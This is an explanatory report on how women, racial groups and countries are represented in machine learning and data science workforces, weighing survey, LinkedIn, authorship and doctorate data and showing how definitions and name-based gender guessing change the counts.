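# Demographic skew in machine learning and data science workforces, and programmes to broaden participation

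## The claim, its origins and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning means building computer systems that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Data science means using statistics and programming, often including machine learning, to draw conclusions or make predictions from data. Writers on either field often describe its workforce as mostly white, mostly male and concentrated in rich countries. Companies, universities and volunteer groups run mentoring schemes, training courses and regional schools to change that.

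The description makes three claims that need separate counts. The claim about men is well supported. The claim about white people depends on the country and the measure. In the United States, white people hold most computing jobs, but a smaller share of them than of all jobs. Testing the claim about rich countries requires a worldwide count, which no national survey can provide.

### Which jobs count

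Five kinds of worker come up in these discussions. Researchers devise new methods and usually publish them. Engineers build the methods into products and keep them running. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Data Scientists* that data scientists find and clean data, build and test models, and use the results to make recommendations to managers or clients, and that they typically need at least a bachelor's degree. Analysts do similar work with more ready-made tools and less programming. Annotators label the examples used to train or test a system, for instance by marking which photographs contain a pedestrian.

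Researchers define this workforce differently. Green and Lamby, in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, counted people with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. This definition includes researchers and engineers but excludes annotators. Other researchers use job advertisements. According to the think tank interface, in *Solving Europe’s AI Talent Equation*, they commonly count a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it mentions one AI skill, or require two skills to avoid including unrelated jobs. For its own study, interface sorted supply and demand into three levels of skill.

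The reported share of women among data scientists can differ by a factor of about two, depending on whether they are counted with software developers or with mathematical occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2025 does not list data scientists separately. In that table, women made up 20.3% of software developers and 41.8% of people in "other mathematical science occupations". Computer and information research scientists, the official job title closest to a machine learning researcher, numbered only 29,000, and the Bureau published no breakdown of them by sex or race.

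### The two best-known statements

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave the claim a memorable name in her 2016 *New York Times* article "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". In 2019 she and two colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, wrote a widely cited report on it.

In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) compiled published figures, which are now dated. Women were 18% of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and men held more than 80% of AI professorships. Black workers were 2.5% of Google's full-time staff and 4% of staff at both Facebook and Microsoft. They also quoted Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher and co-founder of the group Black in AI, who recalled being one of six Black people among 8,500 attendees at the 2016 meeting of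 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference.

The figures were also of uneven quality at the time. Those on women cover AI researchers, but the company figures on Black workers cover all staff, including lawyers and salespeople, so they don't show how many Black people built AI at those firms. Gebru's number is one attendee's recollection. West and colleagues cited Crawford's own newspaper article for the statement that the places where AI is made in the West are extremely white and male. They acknowledged other gaps in the data, noting that companies choose what to publish and that no one had data on trans workers. They also distrusted the World Economic Forum's higher estimate of 22% women because it was based on the AI skills that people list on LinkedIn and on genders guessed from first names.

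West and colleagues' main argument connected two complaints that people had usually kept separate: AI companies employ few women and Black people, and AI systems often treat those groups worse. They called these "two versions of the same problem" and described a feedback loop between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools. Their leading example was Amazon's experimental tool for ranking job applicants. It learned from the company's past hiring and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of all-women's colleges. Engineers changed the system to treat such terms neutrally but could not be sure that this had removed the bias, and Amazon dropped the tool.

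The Amazon case is good evidence that a skewed workforce can bias a system through its data, but weak evidence that the makeup of the team building the system affects the result. A more mixed team might have produced the same tool from the same résumés, and Amazon's own engineers found the fault. West and colleagues also argued that decades of work on the "pipeline" from school to job had not addressed the harassment, unequal pay and hiring practices that drive people out or keep them away.

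In *Data Feminism*, D’Ignazio and Klein (2020) place the claim within a wider theory of power. They explain it through what they call the privilege hazard. People whom institutions serve well, such as those whose business banks want, whose papers officials accept and whose bodies fit their employer's rules, seldom encounter those institutions' failures. They therefore have little practice in imagining how a system might hurt someone unlike them. A team made up entirely of such people doesn't know where to look for faults, so even without ill will it releases a faulty product to users around the world.

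The main example in the book's first chapter, *The Power Chapter*, is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American graduate student at MIT. The face-detection software in her class project detected her lighter-skinned collaborators' faces but not hers. D'Ignazio and Klein wrote that no coder, tester or user had identified the problem before, or thought to look. The mechanism is plausible and the case fits it, but a single case cannot show how often people outside an affected group miss a fault, or how often people inside it catch one.

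The book's definition of data science also doesn't match its numbers. D'Ignazio and Klein define the field broadly enough to include artists, journalists and community groups without formal credentials, and one of their seven principles is to make hidden labour visible. But their headcount uses the official US category of computer and mathematical occupations, in which women then held 26% of jobs. That category leaves out most of the people the broad definition adds. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) later restated the principles for AI research and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent.

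### Women's share of computing degrees

Both works cite the same piece of American history. Women earned 13.6% of US bachelor's degrees in computing in 1970–71, according to yearly figures from the National Center for Education Statistics, the government's education statistics office (NCES 2022). Their share rose to 37.1% in 1983–84, then fell in two steps, to about 27% by the mid-1990s and to 17.6% in 2007–08. During each step the number of computing graduates of both sexes fell, but the number of women fell faster. Between 1985–86 and 1992–93 the yearly number of graduates fell by 54% for women and 35% for men; between 2002–03 and 2008–09 it fell by 56% and 26%. The Computing Research Association, a North American body, pointed out in *Sustained Fall in Share of Undergrad CS Degrees Granted to Women* (2006) that women's share of bachelor's degrees declined in no other science field between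 1983 and 2002.

Women's share of graduates then recovered slowly, to 21.9% in 2020–21. In a 2025 survey by CRA, the same association, women were 24.4% of computer science undergraduates, although their number had just fallen by 6%. The share of graduates was 21.3% in 2019–20 and had been rising for most of a decade, so D'Ignazio and Klein were wrong to write in *The Power Chapter* that it had declined steadily to 26% "today". The 26% figure matches women's share of computing jobs, not of graduates.

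### Why the make-up of the workforce might matter

People who want a broader workforce argue that it would make access to good jobs fairer, waste less talent, and lead to better or different technology. Speeches and grant proposals often combine these arguments, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

The fair-access argument concerns the effects on workers. The median US data scientist earned $112,590 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 across all occupations. If sex, race or birthplace keeps people out of such work, they lose income and standing, regardless of what they would have built. To support this argument, a researcher has to find barriers, such as equally qualified applicants getting fewer interviews or staff earning less for the same job. A group's low share of the workforce is not enough evidence, because part of the gap may come from what people choose to study,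 and there is disagreement about how free those choices are.

The argument from lost talent is that an employer who in effect recruits from half the population gets less done, because it hires fewer good people, or worse ones. The National Science Board, in *STEM Talent* (2026), called talent "the bedrock" of American science and engineering and a key part of the country's competitiveness. To support the argument, evidence must show that capable people stay out of machine learning and data science or leave, and that they would have contributed more there than in whatever they do instead. The second condition matters because a gifted statistician who goes into medicine still contributes to the economy.

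Another reason for broadening participation is that a different workforce might study other problems or build systems that work well for more people. West and colleagues and D'Ignazio and Klein rely heavily on this reason, which is the hardest to establish. A researcher would have to compare teams of different make-up doing similar work and rule out a selection effect, meaning a difference caused by who chose, or was chosen, to take part rather than by the thing being studied. For example, if mixed teams found more faults in face-recognition software, the cause might be that such teams form mainly at companies that already spend more on testing. The argument based on fair access does not depend on the evidence about technology.

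### Representation ratio, stock and flow

The representation ratio is a group's share of the field divided by its share of a stated comparison population. A ratio below 1 means the group is underrepresented relative to that population. Women held 27.5% of US computer and mathematical jobs in 2025. They made up 47.1% of all employed people in 2024 (76.0 million of 161.3 million), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*. The ratio is therefore 0.58, meaning women hold 58 of these jobs for every 100 they would hold if the shares matched.

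A share and a ratio can point in opposite directions. White workers held 62.2% of the same jobs, a clear majority. They also made up about 75% of everyone in work outside farming in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries* for 2025, which puts their ratio at 0.82. So this workforce is mostly white, and it is less white than the rest of the economy. (The Bureau counts Hispanic people under whichever race they report; a count of non-Hispanic white people would come out differently.)

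The verdict also turns on the comparison population. Here is the same 27.5% set against four of them:

| Comparison population (US) | Women's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in work, 2024 | 47.1% | 0.58 |
| Mathematics and statistics bachelor's graduates, 2023 | about 40% | 0.69 |
| Computing bachelor's graduates, 1983–84 | 37.1% | 0.74 |
| Computing bachelor's graduates, 2020–21 | 21.9% | 1.26 |

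Women are slightly more than half of US adults and a larger majority of new graduates, so using either group as the benchmark would lower the ratio below 0.58. Women look overrepresented when the benchmark is recent computing graduates. None of these results is a mistake, because the comparisons test different things. A comparison with all adults or all workers tests whether the field's makeup matches society's. A comparison with computing graduates tests whether women get from the degree to the job about as often as men do. It takes the choice of degree as given, so it leaves out any unfairness at school or university.

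The narrow comparison also has a practical weakness, because the class of 2021 poorly represents the current workforce. Data scientists commonly hold degrees in mathematics, statistics, business or engineering as well as computing, and people now in work graduated over a span of about forty years, including years when women earned more than a third of computing degrees.

Leaving the base of a percentage unstated can lead to faulty comparisons. D'Ignazio and Klein noted that 12% of the women in computer and mathematical jobs were Black or Latina, and gave this alongside their figure of 22.5% for Black and Latina women in the US population. A ratio of the two would be meaningless, because the 12% is a share of the women in those jobs, while the 22.5%, as they worded it, is a share of the whole population, including men.

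A group's share of a workforce can be measured in the stock, meaning everyone now in a job, or in the flow, meaning the people hired or leaving in a given period. There were about 245,900 data scientist jobs in the United States in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 23,400 openings a year until 2034, roughly 8,250 from growth and 15,150 from departures. Suppose, for illustration, that women hold 25% of the jobs today, that employers give women half of all openings from now on, and that men and women leave at the same rate. Women would hold 27.3% of the jobs after one year and about 39% after ten, even though the Bureau expects the occupation to grow by a third. Women's share of the stock can therefore be low even if this year's hiring is even-handed, and a programme that transforms hiring may take a decade to show up in a headcount. If women also left at a higher rate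 than men, equal hiring would never produce equal numbers.

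## How many women work in the field, and why the figures differ

Published figures for women's share of the AI workforce range from under 20% to about a third. Much of the variation comes from who is counted. Women make up a smaller share of people in specialist AI jobs than of people who list AI skills on a networking site but do some other job. Many researchers also guess gender from first names, which can change the result by several percentage points.

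### A count from 1.6 million online profiles

The 22% figure comes from the think tank interface. In *AI's Missing Link*, Pal, Lazzaroni and Mendoza (2024) started with 659 million profiles that the workforce data company Revelio Labs had assembled from public career pages, CVs and job postings. They kept anyone who had ever held a job with "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI" in its title, or who had at least one of 11 skills, such as deep learning, TensorFlow (a machine learning library) or CUDA (a system for programming graphics chips). That left 1,587,621 people worldwide.

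About 63% of them qualified through a matching skill alone, 26% through a matching job title alone, and 10% through both. A person who took one online course and lists "machine learning" therefore counts as much as a full-time machine learning engineer. In about half of the skill matches, Revelio's software had predicted the skills from the rest of the profile, and the person had not listed them. The method also misses data scientists who have none of the 11 skills, because "data scientist" is not one of the matching titles, and it would miss a "Principal Engineer" who builds AI systems but lists only general programming. Pal and colleagues looked up 100 people at random and could not confirm that 16 of them worked in AI, although some of the 16 may have edited or deleted their profiles.

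The count is also much more complete in some countries than in others. Revelio has profiles for 94% of the labour force in the United States, 25% in Germany, 11% in India, 4% in China and 3% in Japan. Pal and colleagues assumed that most AI workers have a profile even where most other workers don't. This is plausible for India but less so for China, where professionals mostly use domestic sites. The worldwide figure of 22% therefore best describes people who use international career sites.

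### Guessing gender from first names

Revelio has no direct record of gender. It guesses a person's gender from how often their first name belongs to women or men in reference data, a method called name-based gender inference. If a name has an estimated chance above 50% of being a woman's, everyone with that name counts as a woman. Pal and colleagues left out people for whom Revelio had no prediction, who made up 2.1% of the EU data.

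The mistakes don't cancel out. Let p be the true share of women, m the share of men whom the software classifies as women, and w the share of women whom it classifies as men. The observed share is the correctly classified women plus the misclassified men:

observed = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)m

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − m) / (1 − m − w)

If the software classifies 22% of people as women, and misclassifies 5% of men (m) and 10% of women (w), the true share of women is 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. In a group of 100 people with 20 women, it would misclassify 2 women and 4 men, and so count 22 women. The count is too high even though each woman is twice as likely as each man to be misclassified, because there are four times as many men.

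Pal and colleagues gave no error rates for Revelio's guesses, so the true correction is unknown. These examples all start from an observed 22%:

| Men classified as women (m) | Women classified as men (w) | True share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% |

A method that misclassifies women and men at the same rate always overstates the share of women in a mostly male field. It understates that share only if it misclassifies women much more often than men.

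The 50% cut-off adds to the problem. If 60% of people with a certain name in the general population are women, Revelio's rule would class everyone with that name as a woman. In a field where only 20% of people are women, about 27% of the people with that name would be women, assuming that the name has no effect on who enters the field. Adding up probabilities instead of applying a cut-off would help only if the researcher also adjusted them for the field's share of women, which is the quantity the researcher is trying to find.

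Guessing gender from a name fails most often when the name is uncommon. Pal and colleagues described the guesses for such names as "essentially random", though they expected these names to be a small minority. Guesses are also unreliable for names that both men and women use, such as Kim or Taylor, and for names whose usual gender depends on the country, such as Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Chinese names are especially hard to classify when written in Latin letters. The original characters often hint at gender, but many characters share one Latin spelling, so "Wei" may be a man or a woman. This matters a great deal in AI research, where many authors are Chinese.

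These counts don't identify non-binary people because the reference data has only two gender categories. Revelio's method assigns each non-binary person to one of them by first name, which Pal and colleagues acknowledged as a significant limitation. No correction formula can recover the number of non-binary people, because m and w are also defined only for men and women. Researchers who want to count non-binary people have to ask people their gender.

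### Skills and jobs listed on LinkedIn

Counts based on LinkedIn give higher figures. LinkedIn uses the gender members state or, if they haven't stated one, infers it from the pronouns on their profile or their first name. It leaves out members whose gender it can't infer. Errors in inferring gender from names can therefore still affect its figures, but should affect them less than Revelio's.

LinkedIn separates "AI engineering" skills, which people need to build systems, from "AI literacy" skills such as using ChatGPT. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), which LinkedIn co-wrote, women's share of members listing AI engineering skills across 75 economies rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025.

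The newest national figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It also uses LinkedIn data, and counts a LinkedIn member as "AI talent" if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job, a category that includes data scientist as well as machine learning engineer. Women made up 34.3% of AI talent in the United States in 2025, and between 25% and 35% in most other countries. An undated example in the report's appendix gives a worldwide figure of 30.5%.

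The figure therefore includes people who left the field years ago and people who list two AI skills but work in sales. This group, people with some AI background, is wider than the group now building AI systems.

Women's share of AI talent on LinkedIn also depends on how many women use the site. In 2025, 1.1% of women on LinkedIn and 2.0% of men listed AI engineering skills. Women were 29.4% of the people listing them, which implies that women are about 43% of members. Women's representation ratio is therefore about 0.68 when measured against LinkedIn's membership, but 0.59 when measured against an evenly split population. The effect can be large, as in India, where women are only 30.6% of AI talent in Stanford HAI's data because relatively few Indian women are on LinkedIn. Among members there, 1.09% of women count as AI talent, against 1.04% of men.

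Stanford HAI's LinkedIn figures and those from Pal and colleagues at interface also differ for some countries, where one of them may be wrong. Stanford HAI puts women's share at 25.1% in Germany and 29.6% in Sweden, while interface puts it at 20.3% and 22.4%. For Finland, interface's figure is the higher one, at more than 40% compared with 37.5%. Pal and colleagues also found a share of more than 40% in Latvia, and the highest share among Europe's AI hubs in Milan, at 30.7%. They attributed the high shares in Finland and Latvia to equality policies, and those in Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union's encouragement of women in science.

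Names may partly explain why some countries show unusually high shares of women. Pal and colleagues described Revelio's method once as a model trained on "social security administration data" and once as a check against national census registries. If the model was trained on American records and applied everywhere, it would class many Latvian men called Jānis, Finnish men called Kari and Italian men called Andrea as women. Finland and Italy also rank high in LinkedIn's data, so this can't be the whole explanation unless LinkedIn makes similar mistakes. Still, it is worth checking how the method classes a country's common men's names before crediting its policies for a high share.

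### Whether women's share has risen

The World Economic Forum reported a rise of 5.9 percentage points in seven years. Other figures from the same site show a much smaller rise, or none.

| Source of the figure | Who counts | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum's 2018 estimate | Members with listed AI skills | 22% in 2018 |
| *LinkedIn data*, a method note from the OECD | Members in AI jobs | 24.9% in 2016, 26.7% in 2023 |
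| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Members listing AI engineering skills | 23.5% in 2018, 29.4% in 2025 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Members with two such skills, or an AI job now or earlier | 30.5%, undated |

Each row uses a different definition, so the rise in women's share from 22% to over 30% across the rows' latest figures can't be read as a trend. Even the figure for 2018 differs between the Forum's two publications. In its data for 2023, LinkedIn split AI skills into engineering and literacy, as the OECD's article *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI* explains, and defined AI talent by occupation. It later added people with two listed skills. According to a later OECD article, *The AI Workforce*, men were 74% more likely than women to meet the newer definition in 2024. If women were 43% of LinkedIn members, their share of AI talent would have been about 30%, close to Stanford HAI's world figure.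 Some of the apparent rise from 26.7% a year earlier may therefore come from the new definition.

A rise within one series is better evidence, since the definition stays the same. But the series disagree. The OECD's figures rose by 1.8 points in seven years, less than a third of the Forum's increase. Stanford HAI found that the balance between men and women had mostly stayed flat since 2016 in the countries it covered. In the Forum's data, the gap narrowed in 74 of 75 economies over five years, which doesn't fit the explanation that the world figure rose only because AI work shifted towards countries with more women.

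A more likely explanation is that the Forum counts many people whom Stanford HAI's definition excludes. The share of LinkedIn members who meet that narrower definition rose by 130% between 2016 and 2024, to 7 in every 1,000. The share who list AI engineering skills grew much faster, from 0.1% to 1.1% of women and from 0.3% to 2.0% of men between 2018 and 2025. Many of the newcomers probably list a single skill and have never held an AI job. A manager can also reasonably list some AI engineering skills without being able to train a model. These include the three whose additions grew fastest among members in OECD countries in 2024, which were custom GPTs (personalised versions of ChatGPT), AI productivity and AI agents. They also include AI strategy, which came seventh, and responsible AI, which came eighth.

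Women may also have become more likely to list their skills. LinkedIn can infer unlisted skills from the rest of a member's profile. When it included these, women's share of AI engineering talent rose from 29.8% to 37.7%. (The Forum called this a rise of 9 percentage points, but it is 7.9.) The difference implies that women with such skills are about 70% as likely as men to list them. If women's true share had been 37.7% throughout, the Forum's whole increase could be explained by women going from 51% as likely as men to list their skills in 2018 to 69% as likely in 2025. Nobody has shown that this happened, and LinkedIn's inferred skills may themselves be wrong.

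The number of women who say they have AI skills has grown faster than the number of men who do, but there is only weak evidence that women's share of the people who build machine learning systems has risen. Among LinkedIn users, the gap in listed AI engineering skills has narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. Men were three times as likely as women to list these skills in 2018 and less than twice as likely in 2025, but the difference between the two rates grew from 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points because both rates rose so much.

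### New hires and their pay

In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that women were 26% of the people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, and 50% of those hired into other jobs. The 26% covers only new hires, while the 34.3% for the same country and year covers the whole AI workforce. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that women's share of the workforce is about to fall, because women are a smaller share of new hires than of existing workers.

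The figures don't support that conclusion, because they cover different people. The hiring figure covers people starting AI jobs. The 34.3% also includes people who list two AI skills but work in other occupations, and people who have left AI jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of LinkedIn's AI talent hold AI jobs and that 26% of them are women. Women would then need to be about 43% of the other half to bring the total to 34.3%. That is quite possible, given how many women work in the occupations where people are now picking up AI skills. The 26% hiring figure is the better guide to who gets AI jobs today.

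Women's share also varies widely between AI jobs. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, which draws on the same LinkedIn data, reported that 82% of new hires with the title "member of technical staff" were men. AI labs commonly use this title for people who do both research and engineering, and its median advertised salary in 2026 was $223,000. Data annotators were split about evenly between men and women, and their median pay was $51,000. If LinkedIn includes annotators in its total for AI hires, women's share of the people hired to build systems is below 26%.

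The typical advertisement for an AI job listed pay of about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. This difference makes fair access to AI jobs important, because women get about a quarter of them and half of other jobs. The advertised amounts describe jobs rather than the people in them, so they do not measure a pay gap between men and women. They also do not measure what a given worker would gain by moving into AI, because 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, while the comparison group covers all other work, including jobs that need no degree.

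### Research authors

Counts based on authorship don't depend on what people put on a career profile. Stanford HAI used records from the data company Zeki, which identifies people from their published research, datasets and models. In 2025, women were 27.7% of the AI authors and inventors identified in the United States, which had by far the largest group, about 220,500 people. Women's share was 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, 29.6% in Canada, 21.8% in Germany and 17.5% in Japan. The average across all 21 countries, weighted by their number of authors and inventors, was about 26.5%.

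This data doesn't include China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, so the average could be much higher or lower than the true worldwide figure.

In almost every country, women's share of researchers and inventors hardly changed between 2010 and 2025. This is the best available evidence against a large rise, because a growing tendency to list AI skills could not affect it. But women's share could still have grown among engineers who publish nothing, whom this figure does not cover.

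Earlier studies found fewer women. *Wired* magazine and the Canadian company Element AI estimated in 2018 that women were 12% of contributors to three leading machine learning conferences in 2017. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia, 2019) put women at 13.8% of authors on AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The 18% that West and colleagues quoted came from a wider set of 21 conferences.

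The difference between 12% and nearly 28% must come mainly from method rather than from growth over time, because Zeki's own figures for the late 2010s are about as high as its figures for 2025. Zeki includes people who release datasets and models, many of whom work in applied fields such as healthcare and bioinformatics, while the early studies concentrated on a few conferences or on preprints. Counts can also differ because some researchers count each person once and others count each name on each paper. If men in the field publish more papers per person, the second method gives women a lower share.

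### Data scientists

For data science, the longest run of surveys comes from Kaggle, Google's data science competition website, which surveyed its users each year from 2017 to 2022. Women were about 17% of respondents in the first survey and 22% in the last. Kaggle asked people for their gender, so its results avoid the errors that come from guessing gender from names. They also include non-binary people, who were 78 of the 23,997 respondents in 2022.

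Kaggle's respondents were volunteers from a site built around competitions, and half of those in 2022 were students. The share of respondents from India also rose, from about 16% in 2017 to 37% in 2022. The surveys can't separate a real increase in women data scientists from a change in who used the site and answered the questions.

Official US statistics avoid the problem of volunteers because the government interviews a representative sample of households. But they give no separate figure for data scientists. The 41.8% for other mathematical occupations is a closer match than the 20.3% for software developers, because the government classes data scientists as a mathematical occupation. That category still includes other jobs, and data scientists who describe their work to an interviewer as programming may be counted as developers.

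LinkedIn's figure for the United States, 34.3%, falls between the two official figures. It includes data scientists but groups them with machine learning engineers and people who only list the relevant skills.

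## Race, national origin and country: who is missing and where

The description of machine learning as the work of white people in rich countries mixes researchers' race, the country they come from and the country they work in. Few surveys record more than one of these. Vargas-Solar noted in *Bridging the Divide* (2025) that worldwide figures are rarely broken down by race. The claim about white people is therefore easiest to test in the United States, where universities and employers have long recorded race. The claim about rich countries can be checked against conference papers, which show where researchers work.

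### Race among new computer science doctorates

Many machine learning researchers have a doctorate in computer science. In its yearly Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association asks North American departments who earned these degrees. For 2025 the departments reported 1,909 computer science doctorates, 140 of them from Canada.

| Graduates | Doctorates | Share of all | Share of residents of known race |
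|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresident, race not recorded | 962 | 50.4% | – |
| Neither residency nor race recorded | 410 | 21.5% | – |
| White residents | 311 | 16.3% | 57.9% |
| Asian residents | 166 | 8.7% | 30.9% |
| Hispanic residents | 26 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Residents of more than one race | 18 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Black residents | 14 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander residents | 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

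A nonresident student is one on a temporary visa. The last column covers only 537 people, or 28% of the graduates. (The association's commentary puts this group at 41%, which doesn't match the counts in its own table.)

White people are a clear majority of the residents whose race is known. Non-Hispanic white people are also a little under 60% of the US population, so their representation ratio is close to 1.

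Based on the table, the white share of all 1,909 graduates could be anywhere from 16%, if nobody in the first two rows is white, to 88%, if everybody is. Among the 1,499 graduates whose residency is known, white people would be a majority only if at least 46% of the nonresidents were white. In an analysis of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, The Economist found that about 35% of those at American institutions had a first degree from the United States and about 35% had one from China, so more than half of the foreign-educated authors had studied in China. If the nonresident graduates had similar origins, nearly all of those from outside China, including those from India, would have to be white to reach 46%. Conference authors and new doctoral graduates are different groups, but white people are very probably a minority of those earning these doctorates.

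For Black graduates, the comparison has to stay within the 537 residents of known race. Black people are about 13% of the US population by Census Bureau estimates, so:

representation ratio = 2.6% / 13% = 0.20

The population figure changes by about one percentage point depending on whether it includes people who are also Hispanic or who report more than one race, which barely affects the ratio. Equal representation would have meant about 70 Black graduates instead of 14. The 410 graduates with missing records are unlikely to close the gap, because even if all of them were US residents, more than a quarter would have to be Black.

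Dividing the 14 by all 1,909 graduates would give a ratio of about 0.06, which is too low because this method counts every nonresident as not Black, including any from Nigeria or Ghana, and compares foreign students with the US population.

Because the numbers are so small, the ratio can change a lot from year to year. Five more Black graduates would have raised it to 0.27. The ratio also varies within computing. In information, a smaller field that the survey counts separately, 9 of the 70 residents of known race were Black, close to the Black share of the population.

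None of these figures is specific to machine learning. AI and machine learning were the most common specialties among new computing doctorates, but the association's tables don't break specialties down by race. Of the 1,472 people in the tables who earned computing doctorates in the United States and whose location was known, 93% took their first job in the country and only 23 went to China. Most foreign students who earn these degrees therefore probably join the American workforce, at least at first.

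### Company reports and their withdrawal

Google, Facebook and Twitter began publishing the make-up of their workforces in 2014, after the civil rights activist Jesse Jackson called on technology companies to hire more women and people of colour. Black workers made up 5.7% of Google's US staff in its 2024 report, more than double their share in 2014, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). This gives a representation ratio of about 0.44.

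Fortune (2025) put Latino employees at 7.5% of Google's workforce. It also reported that from 2020 to 2024, Black people's share of the company's leaders rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, while Hispanic people's share rose only from 3.7% to 4.3%. These figures cover every kind of job, as do the older company figures that West and colleagues used.

Google and Microsoft published no such report in 2025, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did. Microsoft told HR Brew that it had moved on to "stories, videos, and insights that show inclusion in action", which readers can't compare with the previous year's headcount. Nvidia's annual filing for 2026 left out the figures on sex and ethnicity that an earlier filing had included, according to Governance Intelligence.

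Other large companies have also cut back on publishing workforce data. In 2025, 24 companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest listed US firms, stopped publishing the workforce form they file with the government, though 60 still published it (Savage and Olson, *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule*, 2026). Among the roughly 1,000 large companies that As You Sow's *Workplace Equity Report* covers, the number disclosing hiring rates by gender fell from 267 in 2025 to 215 in 2026.

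Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, has required companies with at least 100 employees to report their staff by sex, race and job category on a form called the EEO-1. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted to end the requirement, NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The last totals it had published were for 2023. As of July 2026 it had collected the 2024 forms but not released the results.

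Outsiders can no longer check whether the rise in Black employment at Google has continued or reversed. The commission could never publish a single company's form, so the public depended on companies to release their own. Industry-wide figures will also end if companies stop filing the forms. The government's household survey still gives the racial make-up of computing occupations, but it doesn't identify employers.

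The loss of EEO-1 data does limited harm to research on the machine learning workforce, because the form has only ten job categories, from executives to labourers, and never separated AI researchers from other professional staff. Companies will probably keep collecting the data privately because it helps them defend against discrimination claims.

The old forms showed that the most senior staff are whiter than the workforce as a whole. Across all the industries covered in 2023, white men were about a third of employees but held 52.7% of executive and senior management jobs, according to Savage and Olson. "Mostly white" may therefore describe the senior managers who decide what companies build more accurately than the staff who build it. But this figure isn't specific to technology companies, and Fortune described Google's leadership as largely Asian and white.

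### Where researchers come from

The best-known figures on origin come from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It studied authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS and treated the country of each author's first degree as their country of origin. According to its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), China's share of these authors rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022.

The country of a researcher's first degree is a rough guide to origin and a poor one to race. The method counts a Chinese American who studied at MIT as American, and a Kenyan who went to university in London as British. It therefore works best for countries where most future researchers take their first degree at home, and tends to undercount people from countries whose strongest students often leave at 18.

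The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It was the first to publish these figures, and later reports such as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* took them from the magazine.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
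| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

American research output may have grown even though the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025. If papers followed the same proportions as authors, American output roughly doubled.

The Economist also warned that the conference may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion, while many leading American researchers work at companies that publish little. Its checks on companies gave mixed results. Half of the researchers on a leaked list of Meta's new "superintelligence" hires were reportedly from China. Only 15% of the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, who included marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution.

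American institutions lead among the papers that reviewers rate most highly. At ICLR, another leading conference, Chinese institutions made up about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary papers in 2026, but about 30% on the 4% of papers chosen for a talk, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). American institutions made up roughly 30% on ordinary papers and 40% on those chosen for a talk.

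Even with these caveats, the field's leading researchers are not mostly white. About half of the NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China, where few undergraduates are white, and many of the other authors are Asian or Black. Indian researchers are also numerous, especially abroad. In 2019, people with Indian first degrees were 11% of the authors at American institutions, the same share as people with European first degrees.

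China's share looks less extraordinary relative to its population. China has about 17% of the world's people and the United States about 4%, so each country's representation ratio is about 3 when measured by first degree. Measured by place of work, the ratio is about 2 for China and nearly 8 for the United States, because so many researchers moved to the United States.

Most top Chinese AI researchers who moved to the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, followed up the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

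That result concerns people who were already established in 2019. Newer graduates are less likely to leave China. About a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. More also return after studying abroad. Among those with a foreign graduate degree, the share working in China rose from 12% to 28%.

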